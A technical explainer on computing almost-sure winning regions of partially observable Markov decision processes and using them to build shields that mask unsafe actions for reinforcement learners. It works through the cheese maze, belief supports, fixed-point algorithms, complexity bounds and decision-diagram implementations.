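# Computing almost-sure winning regions of POMDPs for shielding learners

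## Partial observation, shields and the guarantee they aim at

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in an uncertain environment and sees only part of the environment's state. A typical example is a robot in an office building whose short-range sensors detect a wall on each side, a reading that fits many stretches of corridor equally well. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman) traces the model to operations research, and later work on safe learning cites the account in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998).

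A winning region of a POMDP is a set of situations from which the agent can reach a goal with probability one and never enter a forbidden state on the way. These regions are useful in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and some errors are too harmful to make even once. A filter between the learner and its environment, called a shield, blocks any action that might lead out of the winning region.

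### Why trial and error is dangerous

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting. At each step it picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for picking actions, over many episodes to raise the expected sum of rewards. This sum usually weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

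An untrained agent has to try actions to find out what they do. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that state-of-the-art training methods often select actions at random, so an agent will inevitably pick some that harm itself or its surroundings. This is tolerable in a game or a good simulator, where most applications of reinforcement learning have stayed.

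One way to discourage harmful outcomes is to subtract reward for them, but the agent has to encounter an outcome before the penalty can change its policy, and other rewards can outweigh the penalty. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), penalties give no guarantee even after training, when the agent takes the action it rates best. A second approach keeps safety separate from reward by adding a cost function. Shielding, a third approach, removes the unsafe actions from the agent's choices.

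Carr and colleagues state the aim as a condition on the entire training run. If π₁, …, πₙ are the learner's successive policies, every one of them has to satisfy the safety specification, including the first, which may be close to random. The last should also earn as much reward as possible. They note that this requirement can lower the reward, because the policy with the highest reward may violate the specification.

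### Shields for an agent that sees the state

The basic model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. This probability depends only on s and a, not on how the environment reached s. In an MDP the agent always knows the current state.

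Shields began in hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) sought to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits too complex to verify as a whole. They attached a small component that monitors a circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only where it would break one of those properties. In their main example, a controller runs the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. Whatever the controller's timing logic does, the shield prevents green for both roads at once and forces red for both when an emergency vehicle approaches. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to learners. In one arrangement the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, and in the other it replaces the learner's choice if it is unsafe. In their driving simulation the unshielded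 learner still crashed into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed.

A shield has to plan ahead, because disaster can become unavoidable well before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is still safe, but three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres and fill the tank.

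An algorithm finds such points of no return by working backwards. It starts from the set of unsafe states and adds every state in which each available action might lead into the set, repeating this until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region of the fully observable problem, and the shield allows exactly the actions that cannot lead out of it. Koenighofer and colleagues note that this takes time linear in the size of the graph of states and transitions.

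### The cheese maze, where cells look alike

A POMDP is an MDP with a set of possible observations and a function O that gives the probability O(z | s) of observing z in state s. The agent receives z but does not observe s directly. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) assumes, without loss of generality, that every state produces one fixed observation. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) shows how to convert a model with noisy sensors to this form, using a larger state space. Each new state pairs an old state with the reading it produced, so the transition function now includes the randomness of the reading, and the agent observes the second half of the pair without noise.

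Junges and colleagues explain their method on a small puzzle called the cheese maze, which they take from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). The online repository *POMDP Example Domains* attributes the maze to McCallum. Of its eleven cells, cells 1 to 5 form a corridor along the top, from left to right. Three dead-end legs run down from the corridor, with cell 6 and then cell 9 below cell 1, cell 7 and then cell 10 below cell 3, and cell 8 and then cell 11 below cell 5. The goal is cell 10, at the bottom of the middle leg, and the agent must avoid cells 9 and 11, at the bottom of the outer legs. The agent moves one cell at a time north, south, east or west, and observes only which of these directions are open.

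| Cells | Open directions |
|---|---|
| 1 | east, south |
| 2 and 4 | east, west |
| 3 | east, west, south |
| 5 | west, south |
| 6, 7 and 8 | north, south |
| 9, 10 and 11 | north |

Cells 2 and 4 therefore look alike, and so do cells 6, 7 and 8. Observations in the bottom row matter less, because a run is decided as soon as the agent gets there. Chatterjee and colleagues give the goal and the poisoned cells their own observations, which does not change what the agent can achieve. The puzzle is still in use as the smallest of a family of mazes in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026), where each maze has two more columns and one more row than the one before.

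A shield from the fully observable setting is in effect a table of the allowed actions for each state. In the maze, the table must allow the agent to go south in cell 7 but not in cells 6 and 8. An agent that observes only that north and south are open cannot tell which entry applies. If the designer indexes the table by observation instead, all three cells share one entry. If that entry allows south, an agent in cell 6 can walk into cell 9. If it forbids south, the agent is safe but will never reach the goal, because the only way into cell 10 is south from cell 7.

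The missing information is in the agent's history. If the agent has just moved south from cell 3, it is in cell 7, even if other cells look the same. A shield for a POMDP therefore needs some summary of the past that distinguishes this case from one in which the agent could be in any of the three legs.

### Beliefs and belief supports

The most detailed summary is the belief, a probability distribution b over the states in which the environment may now be, given all actions and observations so far. After action a and observation z, the new belief b′ follows from Bayes' rule:

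b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) / Pr(z | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of arriving in s′, the factor O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z there, and dividing by the overall probability of observing z makes the new values add up to one. This update requires knowing every transition probability. Even a POMDP with two states also has infinitely many possible beliefs.

The belief support is a coarser summary. It is the set of states with positive probability in the belief, in other words the set of states in which the environment may be. If B is the current support, the support after action a and observation z is

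B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }

After action a and observation z, the updated support contains all states that can produce z and that some state in B can move to under a. The update depends only on which probabilities are positive, not on their size. A finite POMDP also has finitely many supports.

An agent starts in one of the three legs of the cheese maze and observes that north and south are open, so its support is {6, 7, 8}. It goes north to cell 1, 3 or 5. These cells produce different observations, so the next observation reduces the support to a single cell. If that cell is 1 and the agent goes east, the support becomes {2}. Cell 4 would produce the same observation, but the update rule excludes it because the agent cannot reach it from cell 1 in one step. Another step east gives {3}, and a step south gives {7}. The agent now receives the same observation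 as at the start, but its support has one member instead of three. Going south is safe with support {7} and unsafe with support {6, 7, 8}, but a table indexed by observation cannot distinguish the two cases.

Supports can also grow. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) uses a fourteen-cell version of the maze, in which each leg has two look-alike cells above its end and moves slip with probability 0.1. If a slip leaves the agent in place, an agent that tries to move from the upper of these cells to the lower one cannot tell whether it has succeeded, so its support grows from one cell to two. This cannot happen in the eleven-cell maze, because neighbouring cells always look different and the agent can tell when a move fails.

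A support lists the states an agent could be in, without their probabilities. An agent that is 98 percent sure of being in cell 7, with one percent each for cells 6 and 8, has the same support as an agent that considers all three equally likely. The two agents would need to make different decisions under a specification that tolerates some risk. When the specification requires probabilities of exactly zero and exactly one, the difference between them doesn't affect the decision.

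### Reaching the goal almost surely

A policy for a POMDP maps each history of observations and actions to a next action or a probability distribution over next actions. It must treat two runs with the same observations and actions alike, since the agent cannot tell them apart. A memoryless policy depends only on the latest observation.

A reach-avoid specification consists of two sets of states, REACH and AVOID, which in the maze are {10} and {9, 11}. Junges and colleagues call a policy winning from a belief if it enters AVOID with probability zero and arrives in REACH with probability one. A belief is winning if some policy wins from it. The agent that starts in one of the three legs has a winning belief, because it can go north, identify the junction and walk round to cell 10.

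Both halves of the specification are necessary. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever avoids all danger but never reaches the goal. Some states are also harmless in themselves, but the goal cannot be reached from them. Koenighofer and colleagues mention a drone that drains its battery before it reaches its destination. The drone has hit nothing but will never arrive, and a shield that enforced only the avoid half would allow this.

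A guarantee that holds "with probability one", or almost surely, is slightly weaker than one that holds "in every possible run", or surely. The two can differ when moves can fail. In the hallway problems that Chatterjee and colleagues study, a robot's action succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. If moves in the cheese maze fail at the same rate, an agent that keeps trying to go south from cell 7 is still there after n attempts with probability 0.2ⁿ, which is 4 percent after two attempts and about one in ten million after ten. This probability tends to zero, so the agent reaches the goal almost surely, but not surely, because one infinite run in which every attempt fails remains possible.

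Requiring sure reaching treats the environment as an opponent that may make every move fail. No policy in the slippery maze could then win from any cell except the goal itself, which seems too strict for a robot whose wheels occasionally spin. Almost-sure reaching is less strict, but it sets no upper limit on the number of steps.

On the avoid side, the distinction disappears. A run that enters cell 9 does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. If the probability of entering AVOID is zero, then no possible run enters it. The specification therefore rules out an action with a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in a forbidden state, just as it rules out one with an even chance. Koenighofer and colleagues concede that ignoring the difference between likely and unlikely events may be overly conservative. They also describe shields that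 allow an action as long as the risk over a fixed number of steps can stay below a threshold. Those shields depend on the actual probabilities, which are often hard to obtain.

### Only the graph of transitions has to be known

For almost-sure reach-avoid specifications, whether a belief is winning depends only on its support. Junges and colleagues state this as a lemma. If a policy wins from a belief b, it reaches the goal from b with probability one. This probability is the average of the policy's probabilities of reaching the goal from each state in the support, weighted by b. Since none of these can exceed one, their average is one only if each of them is one. So the policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state in the support, and hence from any other belief with the same support. The same argument, with zero in place of one, shows that the policy reaches the forbidden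 states with probability zero from any such belief. A support can therefore be called winning, and a winning region is a set of winning supports.

The exact transition probabilities do not matter either. Fixing a policy with finite memory turns the POMDP into a finite Markov chain, a random process with no choices left in it, and Chatterjee and colleagues observe that what happens with probability one in such a chain depends only on which transitions are possible. If the failure rate in the slippery maze were 0.99 instead of 0.2, the agent in cell 7 would need 100 attempts on average instead of 1.25, but it would still reach the goal almost surely.

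The designer of a shield therefore needs the graph of the POMDP: the states, the transitions that have positive probability, and the observations that each state can produce. The designer doesn't need to know the probabilities or rewards, and the learner can discover what it needs to know about them during training. Knowing the graph is a much weaker requirement than having a complete model, but still a substantial one. According to Carr and colleagues, the graph must contain exactly the transitions of the real environment for a reach-avoid specification. If the specification only requires the agent to avoid certain states, the graph may contain extra transitions, because these can only make the shield more cautious.

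Extra transitions in the model are harmful when the agent has a goal to reach, because the computation may rely on a passage that does not exist. Suppose a locked door separates cell 7 from cell 10, but the model treats it as open. The analysis will count {7} as winning, and the agent will push at the door forever. A missing transition is worse because it also undermines the guarantee that the agent avoids bad states. If wind can blow a drone sideways into a wall but the model omits this transition, the shield will let the drone fly close to the wall.

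## Computing the largest winning region exactly

The graph of a POMDP is enough to compute its maximal winning region, the set of all supports from which some policy wins. The standard approach replaces the POMDP with a fully observable decision process over supports and deletes losing supports until only winning ones remain. However, the number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states.

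### The belief-support MDP

The belief-support MDP of a POMDP is a Markov decision process whose states are the belief supports. All states in a support share the observation the agent has just received. The n states that share an observation form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, and summing over all observations gives the number of supports. In the cheese maze, the three cells with only north and south open form seven supports, as do the three cells at the bottom. Cells 2 and 4 together form three, and cells 1, 3 and 5 form one each. The total is 20, out of 2,047 non-empty sets of cells.

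An action leads from a support B to one new support for each observation that can follow, according to the update rule for supports. If moves can fail, going north from {6, 7, 8} has four possible results: {1}, {3}, {5} and {6, 7, 8} itself. Each of these transitions gets some positive probability. Junges and colleagues don't specify the values because they treat them as irrelevant.

A support is forbidden if it contains at least one state in AVOID. Defining the goal takes more care, because an agent may reach a goal state without noticing.

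### Deleting supports in rounds

The algorithm maintains a set W of supports that may still be winning. At the start, W contains every support without an AVOID state. An action is safe in a support B if all of its possible results are in W. Each round then has three steps:

1. For every support in W, find the safe actions.
2. For every support B in W and every state s in B, look for a path from s to a goal state on which the agent only takes actions that are safe in its support at that moment.
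3. Delete every support that contains a state without such a path.

The rounds continue until one of them deletes nothing. More than one round may be needed because deleting a support can make an action unsafe elsewhere, which can cut the paths of other supports.

The search in step 2 runs over pairs (s, B), where s is the true state and B is the agent's support. It starts with the pairs in which s is a goal state, then repeatedly adds each pair from which one safe action can lead to a pair already found, until there are no more to add. The algorithm as a whole computes a nested fixed point, because this search grows a set inside an outer computation that shrinks W.

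The algorithm never deletes a winning support. If a policy wins from B, let V be the set of all supports that can arise while the agent follows it. No support in V contains an AVOID state, so all of V is in W at the start. As long as V is still in W, every action the policy takes is safe, because it leads only to supports in V. The policy also reaches the goal with probability one from every state in these supports, so each of those states has a path to the goal. Every round therefore keeps all of V, including B.

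The supports that remain at the end are also winning. Suppose the agent always picks at random among the safe actions of its current support. It never enters AVOID, because its support never leaves W. The pairs of true state and support form a finite Markov chain, and every pair has a path to the goal. If there are N pairs, then from any of them the agent reaches the goal within N steps with probability at least q, for some q > 0. The probability that it has not reached the goal after k·N steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

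Each round except the last deletes at least one support, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of supports. Each round takes time linear in the size of the graph of pairs. The total time is therefore polynomial in the number of supports, and the computation is hard because there can be many of them.

If the designer only wants to avoid certain states, step 2 is unnecessary, and the algorithm is the one for fully observable shields, applied to supports instead of states. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) state in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* that this method is exact, meaning that the agent can avoid the forbidden states with probability one in the POMDP if and only if it can do so in the process over supports.

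### The maze solved by hand

Suppose that any move in the cheese maze may fail and leave the agent where it is. Six of the 20 supports contain cell 9 or cell 11, so W starts with the other 14. Going south is unsafe in six of the seven supports that contain only cells from {6, 7, 8}. From {6, 7}, for example, it can lead to {9, 10}, which is not in W. It is safe in {7}, where it leads either to {10} or back to {7}. All other moves are safe.

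The search works backwards from cell 10. The table below shows how many successful moves the agent needs from the worst-placed cell of each support if it takes the shortest safe path.

| Successful moves to the goal | Supports |
|---|---|
| 0 | {10} |
| 1 | {7} |
| 2 | {3} |
| 3 | {2}, {4}, {2, 4} |
| 4 | {1}, {5} |
| 5 | {6}, {8}, {6, 8}, {6, 7}, {7, 8}, {6, 7, 8} |

Every cell in every support has a path, so the first round deletes nothing and the algorithm stops. All 14 supports win.

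In the support {2, 4}, the shortest path from cell 2 starts to the east and the one from cell 4 starts to the west. The agent does not know which cell it is in, but if it chooses randomly, it has a positive probability of following either path. Step 2 can therefore search for a path from each state separately, even though the agent has to treat these states alike. The agent could also manage without randomness here, because if it always goes west from {2, 4}, it will arrive in cell 1 or cell 3 and recognise which one it is in.

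### A hole outside the list of forbidden states

We can add a one-way hole below cell 2 of the maze. An agent that goes south from cell 2 falls in and can never leave. The hole is not in AVOID, so only the reach half of the specification rules it out. The hole also changes what the agent observes. Cell 2 now has openings to the east, west and south, like cell 3, and cell 4 no longer looks like any other cell.

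There are now 21 supports. The support {2, 3} replaces {2, 4}, and the hole has its own support. W again leaves out the six that contain cell 9 or cell 11, so it starts with 15.

In the first round, going south still counts as safe in {2, 3} because it can lead only to {7}, the hole or back to {2, 3}, all of which are in W. But the search finds no path from the hole to cell 10, so the algorithm deletes the hole's support. This makes going south unsafe in {2} and {2, 3} in the second round, though it remains safe in {3}. The other 14 supports still have paths to cell 10 from all their cells, so the algorithm stops.

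The agent now needs a detour. Suppose it knows it is in cell 2 and moves east. It can't tell whether the move has succeeded, because cells 2 and 3 look alike, so its support becomes {2, 3}. It is not allowed to go south, even if moves succeed 80 percent of the time and it is therefore probably in cell 3. It has to continue east until it observes openings only to the east and west, which means it is in cell 4. From there it goes west until the observation changes. Its support is then {3}, and it can safely go south.

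The algorithm needs no special rule for gathering information, because the graph represents going to cell 4 to learn the agent's position as an ordinary path through the support {4}.

### Subsets of winning supports win, but unions may lose

If a support B is winning, so is every non-empty subset of B, because a policy that wins from B also wins from every state in B. An agent that has ruled out some of these states can therefore follow the same policy.

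A program can therefore store a winning region as a list of its largest supports. For the original maze, the six sets {1}, {2, 4}, {3}, {5}, {6, 7, 8} and {10} represent all 14 winning supports. To test whether a support wins, the program checks whether one of the six contains it.

The union of two winning supports may not be winning, even if all the states in it look alike. The tiger problem, which Cassandra and colleagues introduced, is a simple example. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. If it knows where the tiger is, it can open the other door, so both single-state supports are winning. An agent that considers both positions possible cannot safely open either door, and listening doesn't help if the agent can mishear.

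The two winning supports require different policies. Junges and colleagues show that a union wins if a single policy, which chooses its actions from the observations and actions alone, wins from both parts. They also point out that policies for different supports can always be combined if the agent knows its initial support, because it can then select the policy for that support. One policy can therefore win from every support in the region, although it may not win from their unions.

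### Traps and goals that the agent cannot see

Step 2 requires a path from every state in a support. A simpler test would only look for a path from the support to a goal support in the belief-support MDP. Junges and colleagues define the maximal winning region in this simpler way. For them, a goal support is one whose states are all in REACH, and a support wins if the agent can reach a goal support almost surely in the belief-support MDP. They treat this as equivalent to winning in the POMDP. The two versions give the same answer for the cheese maze, with or without the hole, but can disagree on other models.

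A four-state example from Chatterjee and colleagues shows how the simpler version can accept a losing support. They use it to study a different question, whether an agent can stay safe with positive probability, but it applies here if state 3 is the goal. The agent has only one action. From state 0, the environment can move to state 1 or state 2. From state 1, it can stay or move to state 3, and it never leaves state 2. States 0, 1 and 2 look the same to the agent, but state 3 looks different.

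The agent's belief support changes from {0} to {1, 2}, and each later step leads either back to {1, 2} or to {3}. In the belief-support MDP, the step to {3} has the same positive probability every time, so the agent reaches {3} almost surely. In the POMDP, however, the agent never reaches {3} if the environment has gone to state 2.

The mistake comes from treating that probability as constant. Suppose the environment goes to states 1 and 2 with equal probability, and moves from state 1 to state 3 with probability one half at each step. If k steps have passed in {1, 2} without reaching state 3, the probability that the environment is still in state 1 is 1/(2ᵏ + 1). After ten steps this is 1 in 1,025. The chance of moving on shrinks so quickly that the probability of ever reaching the goal is only one half. Step 2 avoids this error. State 2 has no path to state 3, so the algorithm deletes {1,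 2} and then {0}.

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of mismatch and attributes it to losses of information that accumulate over time. It also identifies a class of POMDPs, called weakly revealing, in which a winning policy over supports also wins in the POMDP. In these POMDPs, the agent almost surely learns the exact state infinitely often, whatever policy it follows, so a trap cannot remain hidden in a larger support forever.

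Finding states like state 2 in advance and adding them to AVOID would work in the example, but not in general. Suppose a second action leads from state 2 to the goal, but from state 1 to a forbidden state. State 2 is then no longer hopeless, because an agent that knew it was in state 2 would take the second action. But an agent with support {1, 2} cannot risk that action, so if the environment is in state 2, it stays there.

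The simpler version can also reject a winning support. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, discuss a process that moves from its initial state to the goal with probability one half at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Like the agent in the slippery maze, it reaches the goal almost surely. If the two states look alike, the support grows from the initial state alone to both states and never changes again. No support consisting only of goal states can arise, so the simpler version counts the initial state as losing. The search over pairs correctly counts it as winning, because both states have a path to the goal.

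This second error disappears if no goal state shares its observation with a state outside both REACH and AVOID, because the agent can then always tell when it has arrived. The maze satisfies this condition because cell 10 shares its observation only with cells 9 and 11, which are forbidden. In training, a designer could meet the condition by ending the episode at the goal and telling the agent that it has ended. The hidden trap is a separate problem, since it arises in the four-state example even though the goal there is visible.

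If the region is missing some winning supports, the shield is stricter than necessary. If the region includes a hidden trap, the agent may get stuck and never reach the goal, but it will still avoid every forbidden state because no support in the region contains one.

Tracking the true state alongside the support is an established technique. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, use it to build what they call belief-observation POMDPs, in which the current observation already determines the set of possible states. Their construction stores further information for more complicated objectives, and they solve the resulting models in time polynomial in the models' size. For reach-avoid specifications, the pairs (s, B) are sufficient. There are at most |S| times as many pairs as supports, where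 |S| is the number of states in the POMDP, so the correction adds little to a running time that is already exponential.

### Why the exact computation can take exponential time

Deciding whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches a goal almost surely is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time on some models. EXPTIME-complete means that some algorithm solves the problem in time exponential in a polynomial of the input size, and that every other problem with such an algorithm can be translated into this one in polynomial time. Belly and colleagues credit the result to a 2008 paper by Baier, Bertrand and Größer. In their 2009 paper, Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the upper bound to earlier work and prove the lower bound in detail.

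Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no EXPTIME-complete problem has one either. This is a stronger result than we have for NP-complete problems, which lack polynomial-time algorithms only if P and NP differ, and nobody has proved that they do. With full observability, however, polynomial-time algorithms exist for almost-sure reaching.

The proof of the lower bound starts from alternating Turing machines, which are theoretical computers that make two kinds of choices. For the first kind, at least one option must lead to acceptance, and for the second kind, every option must. With a polynomial amount of memory, these machines can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. An earlier construction turns a machine and its input into a game of partial observation between an agent and an opponent. The agent can ensure that it reaches a particular accepting state if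 and only if the machine accepts the input.

Chatterjee and colleagues replace the opponent's choices with uniformly random ones. If the agent can win against every opponent, it also wins against random choices. If it cannot, some opponent can bring the game to a rejecting state within 2ᴺ steps with positive probability, where N is the number of states in the game. Random choices match this opponent's throughout those steps with probability at least (1/N) raised to the power 2ᴺ. This probability is positive, so the agent cannot win against random choices with probability one. The lower bound holds even when the agent can see whether it has reached the goal.

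Winning policies can also need exponential memory. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with a model in which the agent enters one of n loops at random. The loop lengths are the first n primes, and all cells in all loops look alike. Each of the actions 1 to n moves the agent forward or returns it to the start with equal probability, but action i is fatal in the last cell of loop i. A further action, reset, is safe only in the last cell of a loop.

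If the agent is in loop i and has seen a loop cell j times in a row, it is in the loop's last cell exactly when j is a multiple of the loop's length. If a loop's prime length does not divide j, the action with that loop's number is safe. When j reaches the product of all the primes, every numbered action is fatal in one of the loops, and the agent has to reset. It therefore needs to count up to that product. With ten loops, the model has 131 states, but any policy, even a randomized one, that avoids the fatal state with probability one needs at least 6,469,693,230 memory states.

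Relaxing the specification makes the computation harder still. It is undecidable whether some policy reaches the goal with probability at least λ, for a threshold λ between 0 and 1, so no algorithm can answer this question correctly for all POMDPs. Even approximating the highest achievable probability is undecidable.

Belly and colleagues point out that in some POMDPs, policies can reach the goal with probabilities arbitrarily close to one, but no policy reaches it with probability exactly one. Deciding whether a POMDP has policies that reach the goal with probabilities arbitrarily close to one is undecidable. For avoiding states, however, if policies can make the probability of entering AVOID arbitrarily small, then some policy makes it zero.

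### Representing many supports with decision diagrams

Exponentially many supports are less of an obstacle if a program can handle them without listing each one. A support can be written as a string of bits, one for each state, where 1 means that the environment may be in that state. A binary decision diagram represents a set of such strings as a graph. To check whether a string is in the set, a program starts at the top of the graph, tests one bit at a time, and follows the branch for 0 or 1 until it reaches "yes" or "no". The graph merges identical parts and skips bits that make no difference. In the maze, checking that a support contains neither cell 9 nor cell 11 requires testing only two bits, no matter how many supports satisfy this condition.

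The fixed-point algorithm then operates on whole diagrams, and one operation can add all supports that are one step further from the goal. How well this works depends on how regular the sets are, and the diagrams can still grow exponentially.

Researchers in automated planning had already used this approach. They study strong cyclic plans, which may repeat steps any number of times but must always leave a way to reach the goal. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies explain that finding such a plan under partial observability is equivalent to finding a policy that reaches the goal almost surely. In 2006, Bertoli, Cimatti and Pistore published a method for this problem based on binary decision diagrams.

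Junges and colleagues regard their decision-diagram method as a reimplementation of that approach. They generate a description of the belief-support MDP in JANI, a modelling language for systems with random behaviour, and give it to Storm, an existing program that analyses such models. The description has three variables, *belsup*, which stores one bit for each state of the POMDP, *newobs*, which stores an observation, and *lact*, which stores the last action.

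The description splits each transition between supports into two steps. In the first, the agent chooses an action, which the model stores in *lact*, and the model randomly selects one of the observations that can follow and stores it in *newobs*. In the second, the model applies the update rule for supports, using the stored action and observation to update all bits of *belsup* at once, and then clears *newobs* and *lact*. If the agent goes north from {6, 7, 8} in the original maze, the first step might select the observation with openings to the east, west and south. The second step then sets the bit for cell 3 to 1 and all others to 0.

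The intermediate step is necessary because all bits must be updated with the same observation. Other JANI features would make this step unnecessary, but as far as Junges and colleagues know, programs based on decision diagrams do not support them. Junges and colleagues also use the same symbol p for every positive probability in the first step, so the diagrams contain only the values 0, p and 1, which keeps them smaller.

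The description is short, and its number of transitions grows roughly as |S| + |Ω|² · k, where |Ω| is the number of observations and k is the largest number of actions available for any observation. A POMDP with 1,000 states, ten observations and four actions needs about 1,400 transitions. If each observation fits 100 states, the same POMDP has about 10³¹ supports.

A short description doesn't guarantee a small diagram, and this method ran out of time or memory on most models in the experiments of Junges and colleagues. Because *belsup* records the support but not the true state, the method also uses the simpler test for winning and can miss hidden traps. Adding the true state as another variable would not be enough, because Storm would analyse the result as a fully observable MDP, in which a policy could choose actions based on the true state. A correct version has to search for paths from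 each true state while making the choice of action depend only on the support.

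## From a winning region to a filter on actions

A winning region is a set of belief supports, but a learner needs to know which actions it may take. For a region W, the shield is a function ν that maps each support B in W to a set of actions:

ν(B) = { a : every support that can follow B after action a is in W }

These are the safe actions of the fixed-point algorithm. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) used the same sets in planning, to search for the lowest-cost policy that reaches a target almost surely.

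They also prove that if W is the maximal winning region, the shield allows every action that a winning policy takes. Suppose a policy can reach a winning support B and sometimes takes an action outside ν(B) there. The next support is then losing with positive probability, and every policy fails with positive probability from a losing support, so the policy is not winning. It follows that the shield also allows at least one action in every winning support.

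### One step at run time

Carr and colleagues divide the work between a state estimator, which keeps track of the support, and the shield itself. At the start, the support contains every state in which the agent may begin, given its first observation. This support has to be in W, or the shield can guarantee nothing. Each later step then goes as follows:

1. The estimator computes the new support B from the old support, the last action and the new observation.
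2. For each action available in B, the shield computes the supports that can follow.
3. The shield masks every action for which at least one of these supports is outside W.
4. The learner chooses one of the remaining actions, and the environment moves.

The program can store W as a list of its largest supports, so it doesn't need a table of all supports. Each lookup is then a series of subset tests, and the second step only reads the transitions that leave the states in B.

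The learner can be any program that accepts a mask. A learner that samples actions from a probability distribution gives the masked ones probability zero, and one that picks the highest-rated action ignores the ratings of the masked ones. The learner doesn't need to see the support, and its policy may depend on the history in any way.

In the cheese maze, an agent with support {7}, {6, 7} or {6, 7, 8} always observes that north and south are open. The table shows what the shield does in each case if moves can fail.

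| Support | Action | Supports that can follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {7} | north | {3}, {7} | allowed |
| {7} | south | {10}, {7} | allowed |
| {6, 7} | north | {1}, {3}, {6, 7} | allowed |
| {6, 7} | south | {9, 10}, {6, 7} | masked |
| {6, 7, 8} | north | {1}, {3}, {5}, {6, 7, 8} | allowed |
| {6, 7, 8} | south | {9, 10, 11}, {6, 7, 8} | masked |

A learner that starts with support {6, 7, 8} has to go north, regardless of its policy. Once it reaches a junction, its support is a single cell, and from then on the shield masks only two moves, south from {6} and south from {8}. The learner may still move along the corridor, walk down an outer leg as far as cell 6 or 8, or turn back from cell 7.

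### Deadlock-free and productive regions

A region can consist entirely of winning supports and still be useless for a shield. One example is the region that contains only the support {6, 7, 8}. Going north can lead to {1}, which is winning but outside the region, and going south can lead to a forbidden cell, so the shield would mask both actions.

Junges and colleagues call a region deadlock-free if every support in it has at least one action that cannot lead out of the region. The region {1} and {2} is deadlock-free because the agent can move back and forth between the two cells. But the agent can never reach cell 10, because the shield masks the step east from cell 2.

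In a productive region, every state in each support must also have a path to a goal state on which the agent takes only actions that cannot lead out of the region. The supports {1}, {2}, {3}, {7} and {10} form a productive region. Its shield masks south in {1} and east in {3} because these moves lead to {6} and {4}, which are outside the region, even though both moves are harmless. The agent can still reach the goal, but this shield allows fewer actions than the shield from the maximal region. The maximal winning region is always productive, because the fixed-point algorithm stops only when every remaining state has such a path.

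If the specification only requires the agent to avoid certain states, a deadlock-free region is enough, provided none of its supports contains a forbidden state. The region of {1} and {2} would be enough, and so would a region that includes the one-way hole from the modified maze, as long as the hole is not forbidden.

Carr and colleagues warn that a shield for an avoid specification may block all actions. This can happen if the region is not deadlock-free, or if the shield masks some safe actions as well as the unsafe ones. Their definition and that of Junges and colleagues both permit the second case, because they count any selection of safe actions as a shield. A shield that always masks south in {3} would satisfy these definitions, although it blocks the only way to cell 10. To guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, the shield should allow all of ν(B), or at least enough of it to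 keep the goal reachable.

### Staying safe and reaching the goal

A policy is admissible if, after every history, it takes only actions that the shield allows in the current support. Every admissible policy that starts in the region W avoids the forbidden states, because each allowed action keeps the support in W, the true state always belongs to the support, and no support in W contains a forbidden state.

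This argument holds for any learner, including an untrained network, one whose policy changes in the middle of an episode, and one whose rewards favour the forbidden states.

Under an admissible policy, the agent may never reach the goal, because it can go back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. Junges and colleagues therefore add a fairness condition. A policy is fair if it takes every allowed action infinitely often in each support that occurs infinitely often in a run. They prove that every fair admissible policy satisfies the reach-avoid specification from every winning support.

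The proof is easiest for a policy that, in each support, chooses every allowed action with a fixed positive probability. Under such a policy, the pairs (s, B) of true state and support form a finite Markov chain. A bottom component is a set of pairs that the chain can never leave and in which it can get from any pair to any other. Because the chain is finite, with probability one it enters a bottom component and then visits every pair in it infinitely often.

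Because the region is productive, a path of allowed actions leads from any pair (s, B) in a bottom component to a goal state. The policy takes each of these actions with positive probability, so the chain can follow the path. The chain cannot leave the component, so the goal state at the end of the path must belong to it. Every bottom component therefore contains a goal state, and the agent reaches the goal with probability one.

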